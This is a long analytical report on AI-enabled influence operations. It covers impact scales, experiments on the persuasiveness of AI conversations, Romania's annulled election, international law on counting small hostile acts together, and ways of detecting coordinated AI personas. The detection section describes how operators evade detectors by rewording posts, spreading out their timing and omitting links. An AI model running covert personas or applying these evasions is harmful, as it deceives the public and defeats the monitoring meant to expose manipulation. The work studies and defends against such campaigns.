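| 2 | Content spreads on one platform, or sits on several without spreading | A pro-Chinese spam network whose own accounts supplied all the reactions | The Iranian operation's social media comments |
| 3 | Content spreads through several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press noticed it | The Burke Institute (low end); the Rybar network (top end) |
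| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | A story from an Iranian fake website that Reuters briefly reported | Campaigns in Argentina and Africa (both low end); the Iranian operation's articles |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group "fake" | The Social Research Center |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned | None of these cases |

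The two highest ratings date from October. Johnson reports that OpenAI gave the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first 5 OpenAI had given to an operation it disrupted, and the Iranian group's social media comments received only a 2. The Russian operators claimed to have used a fake official email address to tell schools in Peru to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not trust their accounts of their success.

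An operation with a smaller audience can be rated in a higher category. The African campaign published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained scholar, who almost certainly doesn't exist. Its most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but it was rated a 4 because real news sites ran his work. Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, was rated a 3 because OpenAI did not see mainstream outlets pick up the operation's content.

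Getting into the media can also be easier than it sounds. One outlet for the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports. Another was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before they appear, according to Bot Mutiny.

Nimmo intended the scale to approximate potential rather than actual impact, since a politician may repeat a claim without persuading anyone. A defender can also push an operation up the scale by responding to it, as when a minister holds a press conference to deny a forgery few people had heard of and so puts it on the evening news.

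The scale also underrates operations with a single target. In the port case, the six hundred messages to the journalist might never leave her inbox, so they would stay in the lowest category even if she stopped reporting. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for other operations.

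Governments have no agreed alternative. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compared several methods and found that their terms for impact differed. Many European governments have set up offices for hybrid threats and asked them to assess the damage systematically. According to *Assessing Information Ecosystems* (Csernatoni and Wanless, 2026), most of these offices lack the capacity and authority to do so.

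### How far can a conversation with AI move opinion?

The Breakout Scale does not measure whether people believe what they see, but experiments can, at least for people who have agreed to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three online experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation.

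The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, or roughly 4 points.

Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is a reason to doubt that tailored messages, like those the Istanbul company planned for Malaysian voters, persuade much better than ordinary ones. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped far more, making conversations 27 percent more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade, but it also made them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The gain in persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims, because telling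 another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An operator could therefore persuade people with mostly true claims, which are harder for a government to rebut.

Operators don't need the largest models either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most promising reply at each turn, which raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. AI companies cannot see how people use open-weight models.

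Hause Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Nature also published in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, roughly 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect that earlier studies found for political advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points. Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates, which may explain why they moved less.

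Newer models are probably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online recruits, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

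### Why a conversation differs from a post

Participants in the British experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but they stayed for seven on average, so they must have found the conversations somewhat interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding discussions outside a survey.

An experiment that asks for opinions immediately after nine minutes of argument measures how much the argument can change opinions when people pay attention. People scrolling through social media haven't agreed to consider an argument and may see a post for only a second, alongside rival claims and unrelated posts, so the experiment can't show how many would pay attention when free to ignore it. Among the operations that Anthropic exposed, the one using the Iranian exile group's fake activist comes closest to the experiments, because he held real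 conversations with people who apparently trusted him.

The number of people who see an ordinary post may depend more on the account than on the wording. A member of the Rybar network generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

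The best-known study of a real campaign, by Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023), found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, and worked out which posts by the Russian accounts could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans, most of whom already opposed Hillary Clinton, could have seen about nine times as many of the posts as strong Democrats. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

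The study covers one platform and leaves out the leaked emails, which probably reached far more people through the press. The accounts it examined posted at people more often than they talked with them, while AI can now hold thousands of conversations at once. A survey of 1,500 people could easily miss a shift of half a percentage point, which is larger than the margin in some elections.

### When could small shifts change a result?

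The following numbers are invented. Suppose the port country holds a referendum on its law, and six million people vote. The neighbour's accounts reach 1.2 million voters once a month for six months, with the last wave just before polling day. Each wave makes 0.5 percent of them, or 6,000 people, switch from yes to no. A month after each wave, 40 percent of those who switched still hold their new view, which is within the range Hackenburg and colleagues found for lasting effects.

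The total depends on what happens after that first month. The effect may keep shrinking at the same rate, or whatever remains after the first month may last. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one.

| Result on polling day | Effect keeps shrinking by 60 percent a month | What survives the first month lasts |
|---|---|---|
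| Voters who have switched | About 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Change in the margin | About 20,000 votes | 36,000 votes |
| Would it overturn a yes majority of 30,000? | No | Yes |

If the effect keeps shrinking, extending the campaign gains the neighbour almost nothing, because old effects fade as fast as new ones arrive and the total never exceeds 10,000 voters. If the remainder lasts, each extra month adds another 2,400 voters. Gains in influence accumulate as captured territory does only in the second case. Hackenburg and colleagues checked once, after a month, so their results fit both patterns.

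The calculation may overstate the neighbour's effect because it assumes that every wave wins over new people. In 2016, most of the exposure fell on a small group of users, many of whom already agreed. If only 0.05 percent of the people reached switched each time, the margin would change by 3,600 votes at most. On the other hand, conversations with AI could lead a much larger share of people to switch, though fewer people would take part in them.

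An effect large enough to decide this referendum would also be too small for pollsters to detect. Eighteen thousand people are 0.3 percent of the voters. To detect a shift of that size reliably, pollsters would have to question more than 400,000 people before the campaign and as many after it. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the campaign had caused the shift. So the government could lose the vote because of the campaign and never be able to prove it.

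### Harm that persuasion studies miss

An operation can change an outcome without changing anyone's opinion. The Chinese user's reports claimed that harassment had made some dissidents post less or give up entirely. In 2023 operators apparently spread fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. They also claimed to have provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but could not confirm that the complaints were the reason. The account was still active in November 2025. A study of persuasion would find no effect from any of this, because the operators aimed to silence people who already held firm views.

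These studies can also miss false consensus, because they usually measure people's own opinions after a private exchange. A swarm of AI accounts may leave a dockworker's opinion of the port law unchanged but convince him that everyone else opposes it, so that he stops defending it at work. Members of parliament may misjudge the city's opinion in the same way and postpone the vote, even though few voters have changed their minds. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they think others believe and compare the answers with what those others actually believe.

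Distrust is a third possibility. Eady and colleagues suggested that the long argument over Russia's role in 2016 may itself have damaged Americans' faith in elections, even if the tweets changed no votes. That is plausible, but it makes claims of harm hard to test, because every campaign counts as harmful if it does damage whether it succeeds or fails in public. A government that relied on this argument could justify almost any penalty, and it would be blaming the attacker for damage that its own warnings had helped cause.

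The evidence is stronger for intimidation than for the other two harms because intimidation has identifiable victims, who can say what happened to them and whether they stopped speaking. A penalty is also easier to match to harm done to a particular person than to a general loss of trust.

### Romania's annulled election

In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election without knowing how many votes an influence campaign had changed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November with 23 percent. Most polls had put him in single figures. On 2 December the court confirmed the result after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. They described some 25,000 accounts that had become highly active in the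 two weeks before the vote, and undeclared payments to influencers. The documents suggested Russian involvement but did not publicly prove that Russia had run the campaign.

The court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had begun voting. The judges held that hidden uses of digital technology and AI, together with undeclared funding, had broken electoral law and distorted the contest. They did not estimate how many people had changed their vote. The annulment alone put the TikTok campaign in Category 6 under Nimmo's definition, regardless of the campaign's effect on voters.

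Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. To put him in the run-off, the influence campaign would have had to win him about one in six of his 2.1 million votes, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. His late rise makes that possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, for second place by only about 2,700 votes, so fewer than 1,400 people switching from her to him would have changed the run-off. Almost any campaign, foreign or domestic, could have had an effect that small.

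It soon became less clear who was responsible. Later that December, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, an established Romanian party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should cancel elections only in very exceptional circumstances, when irregularities may have affected the result, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

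Romania reran the election in May 2025, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41 percent in the first round but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Georgescu and Simion had won about 37 percent between them in November 2024. Much of the support for Georgescu's politics therefore seems to have been real and lasting, which counts against the idea that TikTok created it. But the annulment angered many voters, so the second election doesn't show how the first would have gone without the campaign.

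## Does international law let states count small acts together?

Romania's judges annulled an election under Romanian law, without establishing whether a foreign state was involved. A government that wants to act against another state must also consider international law, which permits stronger responses to more serious conduct. A campaign of small acts may never justify more than a mild response if the government must judge each act separately, but it might justify a much stronger one if the government can count them together.

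### Four thresholds and the responses they permit

A government can always respond with retorsion, unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats, cancelling aid or refusing visas. It doesn't have to show that the other state broke any rule. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty that gives the other state's airline landing rights. They are lawful only if that state has violated international law. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must aim to make that state stop the violation or repair the harm. A government that takes countermeasures against a state that wasn't responsible violates international law itself.

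| Threshold | What it requires | Example | Strongest response it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Acting on another state's territory, or interfering with its government's functions, without consent | Secretly arresting someone in another country | Countermeasures |
| Prohibited intervention | Coercing another state over a matter it may decide freely | Funding rebels | Countermeasures |
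| Use of force | Using military force, directly or through others | Arming and training rebels | Countermeasures, still without force |
| Armed attack | Using force of the gravest kind | Invasion | Force in self-defence, if necessary and proportionate |

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contra rebels, but that funding them was intervention and not a use of force. It also held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force.

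Governments also disagree about the lowest threshold for a breach of international law. Britain argues that sovereignty is a principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate. In *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023), the legal scholar Marko Milanovic found that only Britain held this view among the states that had taken a position. If Britain is right, a state targeted by an online operation that falls short of intervention will often have no legal grounds for countermeasures.

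These limits affect deterrence because a threat to act unlawfully is harder to believe. Robinson, Diehl and Pack add in *Crossing the Red Line* that carrying out such a threat can shift condemnation from the violator to the responder. They were writing about nuclear and chemical weapons, but the port government would face the same problem. It could expel two diplomats over the forged recording without any legal finding, but to suspend the neighbour's landing rights, it would have to identify a legal wrong and show that the neighbour committed it.

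Few of the acts in the port case clearly violate sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, says that a remote operation could violate sovereignty if it caused damage or interfered with functions that belong to governments. Flooding a public consultation with fourteen thousand machine-written comments might qualify. Forty fake accounts discussing the port law probably would not, so the government would have to argue instead that they amounted to intervention.

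### What counts as coercion?

The judges in the Nicaragua case called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. They held, without giving reasons, that cutting aid, buying less sugar and imposing a trade embargo had not breached the rule against intervention.

The narrowest reading, which Milanovic associates with the lawyer Ori Pomson, limits coercion to force, threats of force and support for armed groups. It is clear which acts this covers, but it excludes hacking an election's vote count, the kind of act that states most readily agree is intervention. The Dutch government's broader definition covers "compelling a state to take a course of action" that it would not choose voluntarily. That describes a threat well, but a hacker who secretly changes a vote count does not compel the government to decide anything.

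Milanovic proposes recognising two kinds of coercion. In the extortion model, a state makes a demand and threatens or inflicts harm to get its way. He would count harm that is otherwise lawful if it is severe enough, whether or not the victim gives in. In the control model, a state takes away another's ability to carry out its own choices. This requires no demand, and the victim need not know it is happening. Milanovic would include failed attempts, just as a foreign-backed coup plot is intervention even if the police discover it.

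The control model explains why funding rebels is intervention even when the funder demands nothing. But it could also cover much ordinary conduct, since governments constantly affect one another's choices. Milanovic would limit it to intentional acts with severe effects. New Zealand also requires intent, while others think the effect should be enough because an attacker can easily deny its intent. Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, warned in 2023 that under a test based only on loss of control, "any disruptive cyber activity" that happened to affect another state could count as intervention.

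Other scholars would go further than Milanovic. Gary Corn argues deception can deprive a state of its free will just as threats can. Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany think election interference breaks the rule without being coercive. Milanovic objects that they never explain what they mean by coercion. Their approach would make more influence operations unlawful but would remove the main test that separates intervention from ordinary attempts to influence another country.

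Every version of the rule covers only matters that the victim may decide freely. Milanovic argues that pressuring a state to meet an existing legal obligation is therefore not intervention. The neighbour could exploit this by claiming that the port law breached an investment treaty.

### Three acts under the rival readings

The readings give different answers for the kinds of act common in influence campaigns.

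| Act | Narrow list | Extortion model | Control model | Coercion by deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False voting instructions | No | No | Yes, if they stop enough people voting | Probably |
| Covert personas arguing for a policy | No | Only if linked to a threat | Probably not | Possibly |
| Threats to critics abroad | No | Only if meant to pressure the host state | Usually not | No |

False voting instructions are the strongest case for treating an influence operation as intervention. Suppose the port country holds a referendum and the neighbour texts 50,000 dockside voters that polling day has moved. New Zealand's official position lists depriving "a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote" as a possible violation. Although voters could still check the date, the operation works by keeping them from voting, whatever they think of the port law, and investigators can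 estimate how many stayed at home.

The forty personas are harder to fit into the rule because residents can still make up their own minds. Milanovic accepts that disinformation could in principle severely damage a state's control over its political system, but says the effect is hard to measure. He cites Maziar Jamnejad and Michael Wood's view that broadcasts probably break the rule if they are deliberately false and meant to produce dissent, but probably don't if they are factual and neutral. That test works poorly for a persona that gives true information under a false name. Corn's approach could cover such personas, but anyone using it would have to explain why lying about who is speaking overrides a voter's will when so much domestic campaigning also misleads.

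Two acts can have a different legal character together than they do separately. In the lorry example, if the neighbour directed both the border delays and the posts blaming the port law for them, the combination is close to extortion, although neither act is by itself. Four days of delays would probably still not be severe enough to count as prohibited intervention, particularly since the Court found that a full trade embargo against Nicaragua did not.

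Threats to critics are coercion in the everyday sense, but they often fall outside the rule because it protects states, not individuals. A government that threatens an exile for criticising it usually wants to silence her and wants nothing from the country where she lives. The threats against the port journalist are more likely to break the rule if the neighbour made them to influence the law. In either case, the police can treat the threats as a crime, and an agent who came to the country to deliver them could also violate its sovereignty.

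### Adding up armed attacks

The legal debate over whether small acts count together has mostly concerned military force. Under the "accumulation of events" doctrine, several attacks can together amount to an armed attack even if none does alone. Israel used this argument to defend raids on its neighbours during the Cold War. The UN Security Council condemned several of those raids, sometimes as reprisals.

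The International Court of Justice has considered whether small attacks can together amount to an armed attack, but it has neither accepted nor rejected the idea. In the Nicaragua case, it said it had too little information to decide whether Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack. In 2005, it held that raids on Uganda by rebels based in the Congo, even if cumulative, were not attributable to the Congolese state.

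The International Court of Justice discussed this question most fully in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and three days later the United States attacked two platforms. The United States said the missile was the latest in a series of Iranian attacks on shipping. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003*, the evidence did not prove that Iran had fired the missile. The judges added that the incidents, "even taken cumulatively", did not seem to be an armed attack on the United States, whoever was responsible.

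Supporters of the doctrine can point out that the judges had no reason to consider the total if totals never count. But the judges rejected the American argument and did not say what total would have been enough. They also left open the possibility that mining a single warship could justify self-defence. The judgment has had critics. One article, *The Oil Platforms Case*, concludes that the Court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence.

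The argument for counting small acts together is that otherwise an attacker can do unlimited damage a little at a time. Opponents object that self-defence is meant to stop an attack, so a state that counts up two years of border raids before striking back may be carrying out a reprisal, which the law forbids. Adding up the raids may also let the state claim that a large strike is proportionate, when no single raid would have justified one. Two rivals could each count the attacks they had suffered and both claim self-defence. States haven't agreed how closely acts must be connected, or whether they must form part of a common plan.

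Even a generous version of the doctrine would not help the port government, because it lets states count small uses of force together, and none of the six acts in the port case involved force.

### NATO's cumulative threshold

NATO has gone further than the Court, at least for cyber operations. Defense One's *When Does a 'Cyber Attack' Demand Retaliation?* (2021) reports that after the alliance's 2014 summit, analysts largely assumed a cyberattack would have to be as destructive as a conventional attack to trigger Article 5, the mutual defence clause. In NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), the allies recognised that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might "in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. The North Atlantic Council, which decides by consensus, would judge each case separately.

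The alliance's 2022 strategy dropped some of those qualifications. As quoted by the Russian state agency TASS, it said that "a single or cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could reach the level of armed attack. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish research institute, noted that NATO still gave no details of how it would judge such activities. The members repeated the cumulative wording at their 2023 summit. In July 2026 they reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to Article 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NATO Doubles Down on Mutual Defence With ‘Ironclad’ Pledge* (2026), but a promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all does not settle what counts as an attack.

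A month after the 2021 communiqué, NATO responded to the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers by expressing solidarity with the victims and acknowledging that Canada, Britain and the United States had blamed China. This response is only weak evidence that the cumulative threshold has no practical force, because the hacking looked mainly like espionage, which few lawyers would call an armed attack.

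A cumulative threshold could matter if an attacker repeatedly disabled hospitals or power stations. Its use against influence operations is doubtful, although the communiqué listed public opinion among the targets of hybrid activities and said that the Council could invoke Article 5 in cases of "hybrid warfare". An attacker would have good reason to doubt that every ally would support going to war over any number of fake newspapers and forged recordings.

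### Counting acts that involve no force

The port government has a better chance of counting the acts together as intervention, which would permit countermeasures but not force. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can break an obligation through a series of acts that are wrongful when taken together. The Commission had in mind rules that prohibit patterns of conduct, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid. Whether the rule against intervention works the same way is unsettled.

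Several governments already seem to assume that states can count small acts together, judging by statements that Milanovic collected. New Zealand says that a "prolonged and coordinated" disinformation operation could be intervention if it significantly undermined the response to a pandemic. Poland says that a wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign could also be intervention, particularly if it causes civil unrest. Britain would consider an operation's "overall scale and effect". These governments treat a campaign as one large act, so they don't need a special doctrine for adding up small ones.

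That approach has two difficult requirements. First, the port government would have to show that the same state directed the forty accounts, the fake newspaper and the forged recording, which is harder when AI makes it easier to vary such acts. Second, it would have to show that the campaign was coercive and severe. Even a thousand attempts at persuasion do not amount to coercion unless their number changes their effect, for instance by making it impossible for a committee to hold a genuine consultation.

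Allies may not be allowed to help with countermeasures either. Estonia argued in 2019 that states could take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally, but France rejected this the same year. Retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts, avoids the dispute, and no rule stops a group of governments from expelling diplomats over a campaign as a whole.

### Could a clearer law make small acts harder?

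Richard Maass, whose model helps explain why defenders accept small losses, argues in *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) that governments should instead use law for deterrence by denial, because threats of later punishment are poorly suited to the gray zone.

Maass would first define gray-zone aggression as the use of "unarmed means" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. This adapts the International Criminal Court's definition of aggression, which requires armed force. States would then criminalise the methods, including election interference, disinformation and sabotage. They would also share intelligence and extradite suspects so that more of the people involved faced arrest. He would keep armed and unarmed aggression strictly separate, so the new offence would not give anyone a right to go to war.

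He prefers this to building on the rule against intervention, which he considers too ambiguous and which has no equivalent crime in the Criminal Court's statute. He also rejects formal commitments to impose sanctions, because the sanctions would still hurt the countries imposing them and those countries could break their promises.

The new definition would also be ambiguous, because it replaces armed force, which is usually easy to recognise, with unarmed means, which could include foreign broadcasts and grants to campaign groups. Judges would still have to decide when these were directed "against" a country's political independence, much as they now have to decide what is coercive. Maass acknowledges that some gray-zone acts closely resemble protected speech. His draft crime also covers only acts whose "character, gravity and scale" make them a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Unless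 prosecutors could add acts together, an attacker could stay below that threshold by keeping each one small.

Some attackers would ignore the law, and their senior officials might lose little more than the freedom to travel. Even that loss is uncertain, as Maass notes that Mongolia failed to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024, despite a warrant from the International Criminal Court. But influence campaigns also use local researchers and people at advertising agencies and software companies, who have bank accounts and families in countries where police might act. If these people refuse the work or demand more money, the attacker loses something even if it doesn't accept the rule.

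AI reduces that loss because an operation can run with fewer people. The earlier AI-run operation had an expected gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1. If the risk of prosecution adds 0.05 for each person within reach of the police, ten such people raise the cost to 0.6, and the operation is no longer worth running. With two, the cost is only 0.2, so the operation is still worthwhile.

Maass also expects a clear ban to make it harder for attackers to get their gains accepted. That matters when a state seizes land, because it usually wants other governments to recognise its claim. But a neighbouring state that gets a vote postponed doesn't need anyone to recognise the result.

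The law could still help the port government by making responses easier. If its allies had already made covert election interference a crime, their police could seize a contractor's servers without first agreeing that the campaign was coercive. In Maass's earlier model, this would raise the attacker's cost for each step and lower the cost of responding. But prosecutors would still need evidence against particular people, and they could do little about a small team using an open-weight model from inside the attacking state.

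## Can a slow campaign be detected and attributed in time?

To treat the forty accounts, the fake newspaper and the forged recording as one campaign, the port government has to show before the September vote that they were coordinated and that the neighbour was responsible. Coordination is usually easier to show.

### How investigators find coordination

Investigators look for accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) describes a common method in which a program links two accounts if both repost the same item within a set period, and strengthens the link for each further item they share. The program then searches for clusters of accounts that are linked more strongly to one another than to the rest of the network. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared accounts by their hashtags, web links, wording and images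 as well as their retweets. It gave rare items more weight because repeatedly linking to the same obscure page is stronger evidence of coordination than using the same popular hashtag.

The length of the period affects what investigators find. Panayiotou and colleagues tried periods from ten seconds to a day on 14 verified campaigns. With very short periods, the clusters often consisted almost entirely of known campaign accounts, but such clusters rarely appeared in campaigns from Armenia and Venezuela, whose accounts were less closely synchronised. Longer periods caught slower campaigns but also included ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content. Investigators can't know in advance how fast a campaign moves, so any period they choose risks missing campaign accounts or including ordinary users.

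Investigators can also look for resources that sites or accounts share. The French agency's fake news sites shared hosting, for example, and fake accounts may share phone numbers or payment cards. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) looks instead for changes in how a single account behaves. If an account posts about football in Portuguese for three years and then switches overnight to the port law, someone may have bought it.

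None of this proves that a group is illegitimate. Trade unions and protest movements also coordinate, and people who support the same cause read and share the same articles without anyone telling them to.

### What AI personas can hide

Many studies listed in the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) link accounts by their retweets, but an AI persona can write its own posts and never retweet. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much difference this makes by planting invented campaigns, written by a language model, among up to 195 real Telegram channels, many of which covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They therefore knew which channels a detector should find. Each campaign had 5 to 20 fake channels, and each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

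Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector compares | Score in favourable conditions | What the operator changes | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
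| Timing | 0.95–0.97 | Posts go out over six hours instead of five minutes | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | No better than chance |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Each channel pushes a vague message once a day instead of four times | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can evade detectors that look for identical text, timing and links with almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts works much better. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a model that gives posts with similar meanings similar numerical codes, whatever their wording. It found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

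Despite its score of 0.87, the detector failed in practice against quiet campaigns. At most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the ten fake channels in the hardest case, it also had to flag 16.6 percent of the genuine ones, or about 32 of 195. It wrongly flagged 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small. Genuine outlets that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government look a lot like a campaign.

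Real operators may be harder to catch, since the planted channels were only two weeks old and did not adapt. Campaigns will also stand out less if many genuine users let AI write their posts. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns among simulated channels that were also written by a language model, the meaning detector's score fell to about 0.6. That experiment exaggerates the problem, because the simulated channels all used one model, reacted to the same news, and were about 40 times more alike than real ones.

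### Why finding AI text is a different task

It is hard for a government to check whether a machine wrote each comment when the comments are short. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or word fragments). One detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a passage is to two language models. With a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of human passages at 200 tokens, it flagged 29 percent of human passages at 10 tokens. Even with a suitable threshold for each length, it caught only 59 percent of AI passages at 200 tokens and about 11 percent at 10.

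These errors arise because many detectors average a score over the tokens in a passage, and an average over a quarter as many tokens varies about twice as much. If the typical human score stays the same, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of long human passages will flag about 12 percent of passages a quarter as long. Janga and Zhan recommend a separate threshold for each range of lengths, and no verdict when the text is too short. Other detectors fail differently. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that one, RADAR, flagged 61 percent of 50-word human texts. Operators can also train a model on real posts, which makes its output much harder to detect, according to *When Detection Fails* (2025).

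AI-generated content is easier to detect across a whole account than in a single post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on AI messages that imitated real users, then tested them on AI-run Twitter accounts. On the scale used in the table above, the best score was 0.72 for single posts and 0.99 for accounts. Twenty posts per account were enough to score about 0.97. But investigators had found those accounts because they gave themselves away, so today's better personas are likely harder to detect.

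Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify influence operations. A dockworker may use ChatGPT to tidy up an honest comment on the port law, and a foreign agency can pay people to write its comments by hand. Proving that AI-written comments were coordinated requires further evidence, and proving that a foreign state was involved requires more still.

### Adding up small excesses

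*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) observes that single AI messages can look ordinary while their combined influence shows up only in the overall distribution of opinion. This is a reason to monitor total posts as well as individual accounts. Suppose newly created accounts publish an average of 200 posts a week about the port law, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual weekly variation) of 20. A campaign that adds 20 posts a week would raise the average by one standard deviation.

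A single-incident alarm checks each week separately. The usual version goes off when a week's figure is more than three standard deviations from the average, so here more than 260 posts would trigger it. With the campaign running, that happens in only about one week in 44.

A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, remembers earlier weeks. It keeps a running total, S, according to the rule

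S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

where x(t) is how far week t's figure exceeds the baseline, in standard deviations. The allowance k is an amount subtracted every week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The total never falls below zero, so a quiet year can't build up credit that hides a later campaign. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit, h. The table shows nine invented weeks of the campaign with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

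| Week | Posts | Excess, x | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 226 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 208 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 232 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 220 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 218 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 236 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 212 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 230 | 1.5 | 5.3 (alarm) |

No week comes near 260 posts, yet the total passes the limit in week nine. That timing is typical, because the total grows by about half a point a week, which is the average excess of 1 minus the allowance of 0.5. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for these settings, which the table below treats as weeks.

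| Rise in the weekly average | Three-sigma alarm | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 weeks |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 weeks | 38 weeks |
| One standard deviation | 44 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

For a rise of one standard deviation, the cumulative test is about four times as fast as the single-incident alarm and gives slightly fewer false alarms. In the port case, a campaign that began in early February would trigger the cumulative test around the middle of April on average. The single-incident alarm would have only an even chance of going off within thirty weeks, by which time the vote would be due. The single-incident alarm is slightly faster for big jumps, so a government would benefit from running both.

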